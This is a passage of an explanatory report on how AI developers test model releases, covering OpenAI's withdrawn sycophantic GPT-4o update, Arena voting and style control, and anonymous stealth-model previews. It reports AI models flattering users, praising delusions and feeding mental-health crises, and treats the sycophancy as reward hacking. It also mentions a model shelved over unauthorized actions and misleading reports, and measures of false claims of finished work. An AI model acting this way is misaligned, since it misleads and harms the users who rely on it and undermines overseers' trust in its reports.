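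Developers can check more quickly by measuring flattery directly. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, using only posts where the community had decided the poster was wrong. Eleven widely used models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. A developer could run this test on every candidate in an afternoon, and with 2,000 posts the standard error is only about one percentage point. Reddit's verdicts reflect the norms of one community. A model that always blamed the poster would get a perfect score, so the developer should include disputes in which the community sided with the poster.

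Of these measures, the flattery test seems the most useful for routine updates, because it helps the developer interpret the engagement figures it already has. Suppose more users return to a candidate than to the old model. If the candidate is no more likely than the old model to side with users when they are wrong in a dispute, flattery is a less likely explanation for the gain. If it sides with them in 60% of those disputes instead of 50%, the developer should hold it back until a longer trial has shown how its users fare.

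## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within a week. The company's release process had no test for flattery at the time. OpenAI explained what had happened in posts on April 29 and May 2. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later learned much more from current and former employees, including how a version that some staff distrusted had beaten the other candidates.

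### The release and the rollback

OpenAI built many versions of the update, but only a handful passed its offline evaluations. Staff used the name HH for the version that won the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI still released HH.

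OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. The April 25 entry in its *Model Release Notes* describes better use of memory, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

Users started complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model answered that it had potential. It advised another user to invest $30,000 in an obscene gag gift (VentureBeat, 2025). When another pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised their clarity and self-trust.

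By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to give up on HH. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a developer adds to every conversation. A hacker called Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the old and new texts. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that the old text told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

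A new prompt was only a stopgap. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to control behavior as subtle as how a model disagrees. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began replacing HH with the previous version. The change took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and according to Fortune, Altman said on Tuesday that he hoped paying users would get it later that day. HH had been in service for about five days.

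### How training produced the flattery

HH combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, better memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An extra signal can do this without altering the main one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.6, and training makes honest answers more likely. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 7.0. The two answers tie at 40%, so a developer could raise the weight in small steps and see little change until the model starts learning to flatter.

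Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* classifies the case as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developer wanted. That seems right, since OpenAI wanted helpful answers but the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rewarded pleasing ones.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Even if every test is accurate, changes that look beneficial separately can make a model worse when combined. In the invented example below, a developer rejects any model that flatters users in more than 5% of its answers.

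| Model | Flattering answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2% | Passes |
| With the thumbs signal only | 4% | Passes |
| With the memory change only | 4% | Passes |
| With both, if the increases add up | 6% | Fails |
| With both, if each doubles the rate | 8% | Fails |

The combined model fails even if the changes do not affect each other, because each change alone takes the model most of the way to the limit. It exceeds the limit by more if the changes reinforce each other. For example, training on thumbs ratings might make the model more likely to produce answers that please users, while memory gives it more details about what a particular user likes to hear.

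A developer that wants to combine ten changes cannot test all 1,023 combinations, but it can test the full combination and, if that fails, build ten more models that each leave out one change. OpenAI did test the full combination, HH, through offline evaluations, hands-on testing and an A/B test. The interaction between the changes therefore does not explain why OpenAI released HH, although it may explain why the model flattered people.

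The problem may also have started well before April. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal article based partly on interviews with people who trained GPT-4o. They said that even versions before its first release relied heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but GPT-4o was so popular that engineers kept using them in later updates.

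If this account is right, the thumbs signal strengthened an existing push towards pleasing users. That would also help to explain why HH was not the only version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's Model Spec already told its models not to be sycophantic, but no release test measured sycophancy, so HH's offline evaluations of behaviour generally looked good. Some of the company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

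A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was still working on its own tests when it released HH. Cost is unlikely to have prevented OpenAI from having a test ready, because VentureBeat's article on the rollback mentioned syco-bench, a sycophancy test that one outside developer, Tim Duffy, had built.

OpenAI's managers therefore weighed good evaluation and A/B test results against what the company called the "subjective flags" of its testers. They sided with the users who had liked the model, and OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. Willison considered this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

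The A/B result was in any case a poor reason to dismiss the testers' complaint of excessive praise, because such praise would have helped HH win. Suppose OpenAI, having heard the testers, thought there was a 50% chance that HH flattered people too much. If overly flattering updates win 80% of A/B tests and other updates win 60%, HH's win should have raised that estimate to 57%. Managers seem to have treated the win as evidence that the testers were wrong.

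Still, the missing test looks like the more basic failure. If someone had counted how often HH and the previous version praised bad ideas, managers would have had numbers to compare. Without that count, most companies would probably have made the same choice.

### Where the accounts differ

In its first post, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the A/B test or the testers' doubts. In its second post, it disclosed both and said that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

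This is hard to reconcile with the employees' recollection of a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was outside the formal testing process, or if testers privately called the problem flattery but reported it as "tone". But readers of OpenAI's post would think the warning was vague, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one that identified the fault fairly precisely.

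Neither account is neutral. OpenAI was defending itself a week after an embarrassing release. The employees spoke months later, after the doubts had proved correct, and people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Some employees also spoke anonymously, so readers cannot tell how close they were to the decision. But the accounts agree on the main points: users in the A/B test liked HH, some expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

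The employees also revealed that users were more likely to come back daily to HH than to the other candidates. In its posts, OpenAI mentions only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that A/B tests look at "usage patterns" in general. HH's tendency to keep conversations going, which had worried the Model Behavior team, may have helped it win.

### The version OpenAI restored

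OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version it had released on March 27. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, complained that the company had announced a significant upgrade in a single tweet, in which it promised better handling of complex technical problems and fewer emojis.

OpenAI told users in April that they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, GG, was presumably more balanced than HH, but it was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written on X had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

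A rollback can only restore a whole model. OpenAI could not combine GG's mathematical ability with an older version's conversational style without further training, so it had to accept some flattery or give up some ability. As with HH, only the abilities had been scored.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 with the "most recent GPT-4o model". This was probably GG, perhaps with a revised system prompt, because the release notes list no newer version of GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August 2025. On OpenAI's test for sycophancy, where lower is better, the GPT-4o model scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast version than with the GPT-4o model among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

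The earlier version of GPT-4o, GG, was the default for four weeks before the April update, HH, and for about 100 days after it. HH was the default for only five days. Even if HH was several times more flattering, people probably received far more flattery in total from GG. Restoring GG made sense as an emergency measure, because OpenAI could do it in a day. Leaving it in place for the whole summer seems harder to defend, and may have mattered more than the release of HH.

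HH was withdrawn quickly partly because its flattery was absurd. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, said that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". People share screenshots of obvious flattery, such as a chatbot praising a soggy cereal cafe, but they are less likely to notice a model that agrees slightly too often, so public complaints are a poor substitute for testing.

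### Harms and lawsuits

Much of the harm people associate with GPT-4o began before HH existed. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that month and died on April 11, almost two weeks before HH's rollout. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

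The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe people using ChatGPT for many hours a day throughout the spring and summer, when GG, the version OpenAI restored after the withdrawal, was the default for all but a few days. HH, the withdrawn update, may have made some cases worse, but it cannot account for most of them.

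It is also unclear how many of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT. OpenAI says the extent of AI's causal role is still unknown. Some doctors think chatbots can trigger or worsen delusions by telling vulnerable people what they want to hear. This is plausible, but a collection of cases can't confirm it without a comparison group.

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press report. This allegation is about the model as a whole rather than a particular update.

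Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12, 2026, for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. In July, Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reported that the Raine case was heading for a jury. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, and Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* suggests that the outcome could affect how developers test future models. The subpoena may be the most useful of these actions for understanding HH, because internal records could show what managers knew about the testers' complaint before they approved the release.

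### Which promises OpenAI kept

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat faults in behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to offer an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models, announce updates in more detail, and let users choose between personalities.

By November 2025 users could choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and Fortune (2026) reports that they can also adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. These settings let people who dislike flattery reduce some of it, but presumably also let those most drawn to it get more.

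OpenAI only partly kept its promise to explain the known limitations of even small updates. In June 2025, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality in a new voice mode. But the release notes for its Instant models, the fast ones that most people use, list only improvements in the updates from February to May 2026. The notes up to August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase.

OpenAI did introduce the sycophancy test, and it also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because a model can learn to give answers that the grader scores well. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, had warned in April 2025 that a developer might only teach a model "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". The drop in sycophancy of about 70% in real conversations is more reassuring than the test scores, because users did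 not write their messages as a test. However, if the same kind of grader counted the sycophantic answers in those conversations, it could have missed the same subtle cases.

Later measurements are scarcer. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. That suggests its successors have not returned to GPT-4o's level of sycophancy. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, contains no sycophancy score. It covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) did in May.

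These newer tests improve on the old ones in one respect, by simulating long conversations in which a fault can develop gradually, but they don't replace a sycophancy test. Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's tests in this area only check whether an answer violated a policy. A model could praise every business plan it is given without violating the policies on self-harm or emotional reliance.

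A milder form of HH's tendency to prolong conversations also got through OpenAI's release process in GPT-5.3 Instant. On March 16, 2026, less than two weeks after releasing the model, the company updated it to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI had responded even faster in June 2025, when it rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, in under a week because automated monitoring had found more flagged content.

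The pressure that produced HH also remains. OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In December 2025, however, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to the Journal's sources, he thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the extra engagement. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That month, executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, although the Journal does not say those employees were worried about the model's behaviour.

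OpenAI's promise to block launches has the best evidence in its favour. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over unauthorized actions and misleading reports, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can stop a model even before staff use it. Both show that OpenAI will hold back a model for how it behaves, at least when the behaviour could cause damage outside the conversation, but they do not show that it would do so for flattery.

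The August 2026 update was a closer parallel to HH. In simulated conversations about self-harm that were designed to be difficult, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages violated OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

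OpenAI had again given more weight to good results from live users than to a warning from another kind of test. This time it had at least looked for the harm itself, whereas in April 2025 it had relied on whether people liked the model. That makes the decision easier to defend, but only if the experiments were large enough to detect an increase in such a rare harm, and OpenAI's report does not give their size.

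## Anonymous testing on public arenas and API aggregators

An A/B test of ChatGPT reaches only people who already use ChatGPT. A developer can also test a candidate on people outside its own product before announcing the model. It can give the model a codename and enter it on Arena or list it on an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which lets programmers use many companies' models through a single *API* (a connection that software uses to send requests).

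### From a vote to an Arena score

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. The visitor sees only a codename for an unreleased model. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, calls such a comparison a "battle".

Arena, which called itself LMArena in 2025, does not count votes from chats in which the visitor chose the models by name. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site now also starts a battle between two randomly chosen models in 10% of chats with a single model, and votes from these battles have counted towards the ranking since May 2026.

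Arena turns votes into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*. This gives each model one rating, R, and predicts votes from the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is about 0.56. A's chance of winning a vote is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.56), or 64%. A 10-point lead means winning 51.4% of votes, and a 200-point lead means winning 76%.

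Arena's software chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. If there are only two models and A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(640 ÷ 360), or about 100 points. With hundreds of models, some pairs may never meet, but the software can still compare them through their results against shared opponents. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

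That prediction can fail when a model writes better code than its rival but worse letters, because a single number cannot describe both differences. The rating also measures only how models compare with each other, not how good their answers are. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Arena's formula in a smaller experiment and counted both a tie and a vote of "both are bad" as half a win for each model, so two equally useless answers were scored the same as two equally good ones.

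Arena requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating and usually collects more. If a candidate gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents whose ratings are already known precisely, its rating has a standard error of about 11 points. The 95% interval for the gap between two such candidates is about plus or minus 30 points. So Arena can easily separate a good model from a mediocre one, but a developer comparing close variants will often need several thousand votes for each.

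### Arena's policy for unreleased models

LMSYS, the research group that started the site with colleagues at Berkeley, published the first policy on unreleased models in March 2024 (LMSYS, 2024). The table compares that policy as it stood at the end of May 2024 with the April 30, 2026 version (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*).

| Rule | 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Anonymous | Anonymous and unique to each model |
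| Votes needed | Enough for a stable rating | Enough for a stable rating, and at least 1,000 |
| Results | Only the developer sees them | Only the developer sees them |
| Data for the developer | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversation data, with no stated limit |
| Several variants | Not mentioned | Allowed, if Arena has the capacity |
| Score after release | No special label | "Preliminary" until enough new votes arrive |
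| Proof that the released model is the tested one | Not mentioned | Written confirmation, but only for early listings |

A 2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* included a sentence allowing developers to submit several variants. Singh and colleagues argue that a few companies got far more private testing than others. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for.

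Arena requires the written confirmation only when a developer wants a model on the public leaderboard before it is generally available. The developer must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score's appearance, and confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The policy does not describe how Arena would detect a difference.

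A developer that tests a candidate privately and then releases it in the ordinary way has no such duty. Arena marks the score as preliminary, a label it introduced in September 2025, but its policy does not specify how many new votes are needed to remove the label. If the model changed between the test and the release, the old votes were cast on a version the public cannot use.

Developers can also withdraw an unreleased model before its rating settles, whereas Arena will not stop a test of a public model once it has begun. Early withdrawal lets a company pull a candidate when it notices a fault, but it also lets the company drop a variant because the early votes look bad, so the published scores are a favorable selection.

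Every battle must also include at least one public model, so voters never choose between two private variants. A developer has to compare its own variants through their results against other companies' models, which takes more votes than a direct comparison would.

A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does not change the steps for unreleased models. It limits the leaderboard to companies' own foundation models that are available worldwide, and its rules on which models visitors see now also cover "agent mode", in which models carry out longer tasks. It also drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt for a public model, but does not forbid the practice. Removing this permission would be sensible, because a prompt asking for longer or warmer answers might win votes without any change to the model.

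Private tests are a large part of Arena's work. About two years after the site's launch, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Arena relied on donations in 2024, but by 2025 it had become a company with $100 million from investors. It ranks models from the same companies that want its private tests, so outsiders have good reason to care about the exact wording of its rules.

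### Length, formatting and style control

Like the side-by-side choices that developers collect in their own products, Arena votes can reward length and polish as well as quality.

Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model. People at a research conference and online then compared the assistants in anonymous battles. The longer answer won 72% of votes that had a winner. This figure overstates the bias toward length, because some answers are longer for a good reason.

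Arena tries to separate the two effects with *style control*, which adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − S)/400))

S is the advantage, in rating points, that A gets from its style. The software measures each answer's length in tokens and counts its headings, list items and pieces of bold text. For each feature it computes (A − B) ÷ (A + B), so a 600-token answer against a 400-token one gets 0.2. It puts these differences on a common scale, then estimates the effect of each feature together with the ratings.

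Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of voting and compared their estimates with those Arena published in 2024. Converted into rating points, a difference of one standard deviation in each feature was worth this much:

| Feature | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 | 68 | 43 |
| List items | 51 | 39 | 5 |
| Headings | −1 | 20 | 4 |
| Bold text | 39 | −1 | 3 |

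With a 68-point advantage, the longer answer wins 60% of otherwise even contests. The two recent rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so the individual numbers are rough; for example, the 95% interval for length in the first round ran from −6 to 64. The total effect is still large enough to change a release decision, since developers often choose between variants much less than 40 points apart.

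Style control can also change which model ranks first. NVIDIA's own assistant, which Huang and colleagues included for comparison, led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before style control and by 1 point after it. When LMSYS (2024) first applied style control to Arena's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B to third.

Style control has been the default on Arena's main text leaderboard since May 2025. Arena publishes rankings with and without it for text, images that users upload, search and documents. In August 2025, Arena made ratings without style control the default for search again after noticing that style had different effects there.

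The correction can remove credit that a model deserves. Suppose visitors prefer a proof with every step to one that skips the hardest step. The complete proof is longer, so the correction may discount part of its win as an effect of length, even though the extra text made it better. A developer that looks only at the corrected score could then choose the variant that skips the hardest step.

Style control can also remove too little, because it covers only four features that a program can count, and these don't include flattery, humour or a confident tone. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate flattering advice more highly, and a variant that wins votes this way would keep most of them after style control. Asking visitors to read more carefully would not solve this. In Huang and colleagues' first round, voters correctly rejected an off-topic answer in 100 of 102 attention checks,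 so they were reading, but a false answer is much harder to spot than an irrelevant one.

The prompts also affect the results. In November 2025 Arena classified only 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level, and reported that these separated models more sharply. Two strong models may both answer an easy question correctly, which leaves voters to choose mostly on style.

### Training on the votes

Arena shares conversations with developers, so votes can shape the next candidate as well as rank the current ones. Huang and colleagues imitated this in the second round of their experiment by giving each agent the battles and votes involving its own model, plus three more days to train.

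Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's assistant in style-controlled rating, and the median gain was 28 points. All ten agents got both the votes and the extra time, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the votes. The changes in rating were unrelated to the changes in benchmark scores (correlation −0.19).

The model that gained the most went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's assistant to 35 behind, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Since these ratings already adjust for answer length, the simplest explanation is that its original answers of two or three sentences were often too short to help. But the adjustment was estimated mostly from smaller differences in length, so it may also be too weak for an eightfold increase.

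Another model became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, which tests for this, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. This shows that a developer could train on visitors' feedback and damage something the visitors were not judging. It is not evidence that votes inevitably make models less safe, because the agents' instructions had not mentioned safety.

Arena has started to measure some problems that votes don't capture. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as users' disapproval and repeated attempts. An "Alignment Index" followed in October and covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and false claims of finished work. These faults resemble the ones that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

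Such measures also need testing. Arena's first score for steerability checked whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned none if it got everything right the first time. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to cover every turn it could judge.

### What a developer learns on an aggregator

OpenRouter normally charges programmers for access to named models and forwards their requests to the companies that run them. It also lists "stealth models", which their makers offer free for a limited time under a codename. People use these models for their own work, often by connecting them to a coding tool, rather than comparing paired answers and voting.

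This gives the developer information that Arena's battles mostly don't provide. A programmer may let the model work on a large codebase for an hour, and the developer can see where the model calls a tool incorrectly, loses track of the task or produces an error. The developer can also count how many people return the next day, and in many previews it gets the full text of the prompts and answers.

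A preview can test the company's computers as well as its model. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* reports that Chinese-made chips handled every request during one preview. OpenCode, a coding tool that offered the same model, advertised capacity for 100 trillion tokens a day. A developer about to sell a model at that scale would want to find bottlenecks while access is still free.

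Usage is a poor measure of quality, however. *Quasar Alpha*, a post by the coding software company Kilo, reports that the codenamed model Quasar Alpha processed more programming tokens than any other model on OpenRouter for several days, but it was free and most of its competitors were not. Token counts also favor inefficient models, as conversation length does. A model that needs 100,000 tokens for a task looks five times as popular as one that needs 20,000.

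An aggregator preview also has no control group, and the people who are quick to try an anonymous free model differ from ordinary customers. Unless the developer randomly splits the users of one codename between two variants, the preview is most useful for finding faults and provides only weak evidence about which of two good candidates to release.

### From codename to confirmed release

Several codenamed models from 2025 and 2026 have confirmed identities.

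| Codename | Confirmed identity | What users had tested | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha, Optimus Alpha | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Tests of the full-size model | OpenRouter |
| Horizon Alpha | OpenAI's GPT-5 family | An early checkpoint | An OpenRouter representative |
| Pony Alpha | Z.ai's GLM-5 | Part of the GLM-5 system | Z.ai |
| Hunter Alpha | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro | An early build | Xiaomi |
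| Ox Alpha | Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash | The model under another name | Z.ai |

OpenRouter had about 24 hours to prepare the Quasar trial, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). OpenRouter's staff rewrote error messages and changed the identification codes attached to responses, since either could have revealed OpenAI. As the staff expected, experts still identified the developer. Kilo pointed out before the announcement that the tool-call codes had OpenAI's format. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed on April 14 that OpenAI was the developer, and the free versions closed immediately.

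Horizon Alpha appeared in July 2025 and was later replaced by Horizon Beta. Liang (2025), in *Horizon Alpha Coding Evaluation*, tested Horizon Alpha without knowing who made it and added confirmation of its maker four weeks later. Because the model was an early checkpoint of GPT-5, readers can learn little from such results about the version OpenAI eventually sold. The results were more useful to OpenAI, which still had time to change the model.

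In 2026, guesses about who made Hunter Alpha were less accurate. Many people thought it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a news report carried by LexisNexis describes as understandable given the timing and the advertised abilities. The model processed more than 160 billion tokens. After eight days Xiaomi, better known for phones, said it was an early version of its own model, according to the technology site Mentat.

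Ox Alpha was listed on August 20, 2026. A programmer known as unclecode compared nine technical traits of the service with those of known models and found that six matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) quotes a caution about this method: "Matching fingerprints prove shared infrastructure, not identity." Others suspected Xiaomi, and The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* mentions an analysis that pointed to Microsoft. On August 27 Z.ai said the model was its own, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses the company's former name.

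The fingerprint had pointed to the right company, but supporters of a wrong theory had also felt sure of theirs. Technical similarity is good grounds for a guess, but such a guess should not go into a record of who tested what.

Newer codenames had no confirmed owner when their listings appeared. OpenRouter announced Union Alpha on September 16, 2026, and Wallstreetcn's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reports guesses that it came from OpenAI or belonged to the GLM family. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page lists Crouton Alpha, dated November 3, as the work of a company that chose to remain anonymous.

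The confirmed cases probably make anonymous previews look more successful than they are, because a company has good reason to claim a codenamed model that impresses people but can withdraw a disappointing one without acknowledging it.

### Fresh prompts, hidden brands and publicity

The best argument for public testing is that developers cannot prepare for the exact questions. LMArena said in 2025 that around 70% of its prompts each month were new, and concluded that no model could predict what visitors would ask. That conclusion is too strong, because nearly a third of the prompts were not new and a developer with thousands of shared conversations can learn what visitors tend to ask and like. Memorized answers are still much less of a problem than on a fixed test, and Arena limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes.

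Hiding the name also helps because people may judge an answer differently if they know a famous company's model wrote it. Visitors sometimes get around this by asking a model who made it. Arena discards these conversations, which account for less than 4% of votes. It has also found that familiarity can affect votes even when names are hidden. When a battle began inside an existing chat, visitors tended to favor models from the same company as the one they had been using, and Arena now corrects for this.

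On an aggregator, a codename can replace the bias from a known brand with bias from a guessed one. People who believed that Hunter Alpha was DeepSeek's next model were judging it under the wrong brand.

Anonymous testing also attracts attention. An anonymous image model known to visitors as "nano-banana" appeared on Arena on August 12, 2025, and Google released it two weeks later. It became the most-voted model in the site's history, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). So many people came to make pictures with it that their requests spilled into a separate leaderboard for models that only read images, and Arena had to filter them out. Wallstreetcn plausibly calls anonymous testing a new way to build interest before a launch. A company that wants this attention may favour the candidate that makes the best first impression.

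Early results can be very misleading. Ben Davis, a programmer, ran Ox Alpha on 10 tasks from a software benchmark, and it scored above 80%, compared with 65% for Claude Fable 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Davis warned that the sample was tiny. On the full benchmark, Ox Alpha was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting. People who saw only the first result may have been misled, though the developer need not be, since it has the complete data.

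Anonymous previews also make testing harder to distinguish from release. Neither Arena's policy nor OpenRouter's terms for stealth models require a developer to finish its safety tests before a preview. A preview that processes 100 billion tokens can expose people to a faulty candidate on a much larger scale than a small A/B test, and those people do not know which company to complain to if something goes wrong.

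### Who receives the prompts

OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, updated in September 2026, gives users free access in return for their content and lets OpenRouter withhold the name of the company that receives it. If the listing says that the company will train on the content, the company logs and keeps all of it. OpenRouter replaces users' identities with coded identifiers and forbids companies from identifying them. This offers limited protection when a prompt contains a name or a company's source code.

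Listings differ in what they allow providers to do with users' prompts and the model's answers. OpenRouter's *Horizon Alpha* (2025) said that the model's creator logged both "for feedback and training". OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) said that the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them, while OpenCode advertised that its provider for the same model kept nothing. A user who had read one service's terms for Ox Alpha could easily have used the model through the other.

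The agreement also requires users to have permission from everyone whose information is in a prompt, and it bans health and financial information. A programmer who uses a coding tool on a company's files may not know everything the tool will send, and the company's customers will not know about the preview.

For some users, the developer's identity matters more than any other term of an anonymous preview. The US government had put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on a trade restriction list in January 2025. An American business might well have decided against sending its code to Z.ai, but it could not make that decision during the week of the Ox Alpha preview because it had only rumours about who had developed the model. A listing can even mislead users. OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) introduced Cypher Alpha as a release from "Cypher Labs", though it said that the company was fictional.

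Arena's visitors face a milder version of the same problem. They know they are comparing unnamed models, and most type questions rather than upload a company's code. Arena uses automated tools to remove personal data before sharing conversations with developers. But visitors cannot choose which developers see their prompts, and LMArena warned that it might publish prompts for research.

Anonymous testing does not need this much secrecy. A site has to hide the developer's name to keep the brand from influencing people, but it can still disclose the country where the data will go, how long the developer will keep them and whether it will train on them. Naming the country would make the developer somewhat easier to guess, but experts already guess, and users with other people's data in their prompts need the information most.

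## Llama 4 and the dispute over private variants

When Meta released Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised the Arena score of a version of Maverick that people could not download. Meta reported in its announcement that this "experimental chat version" had scored 1417, which put it second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Two models called Maverick

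Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on Arena than on other services, even with the system prompt that Meta recommended, as Interconnects' newsletter article *Llama 4* described. Researchers found the reason in Meta's fine print. Meta had given Arena a version "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

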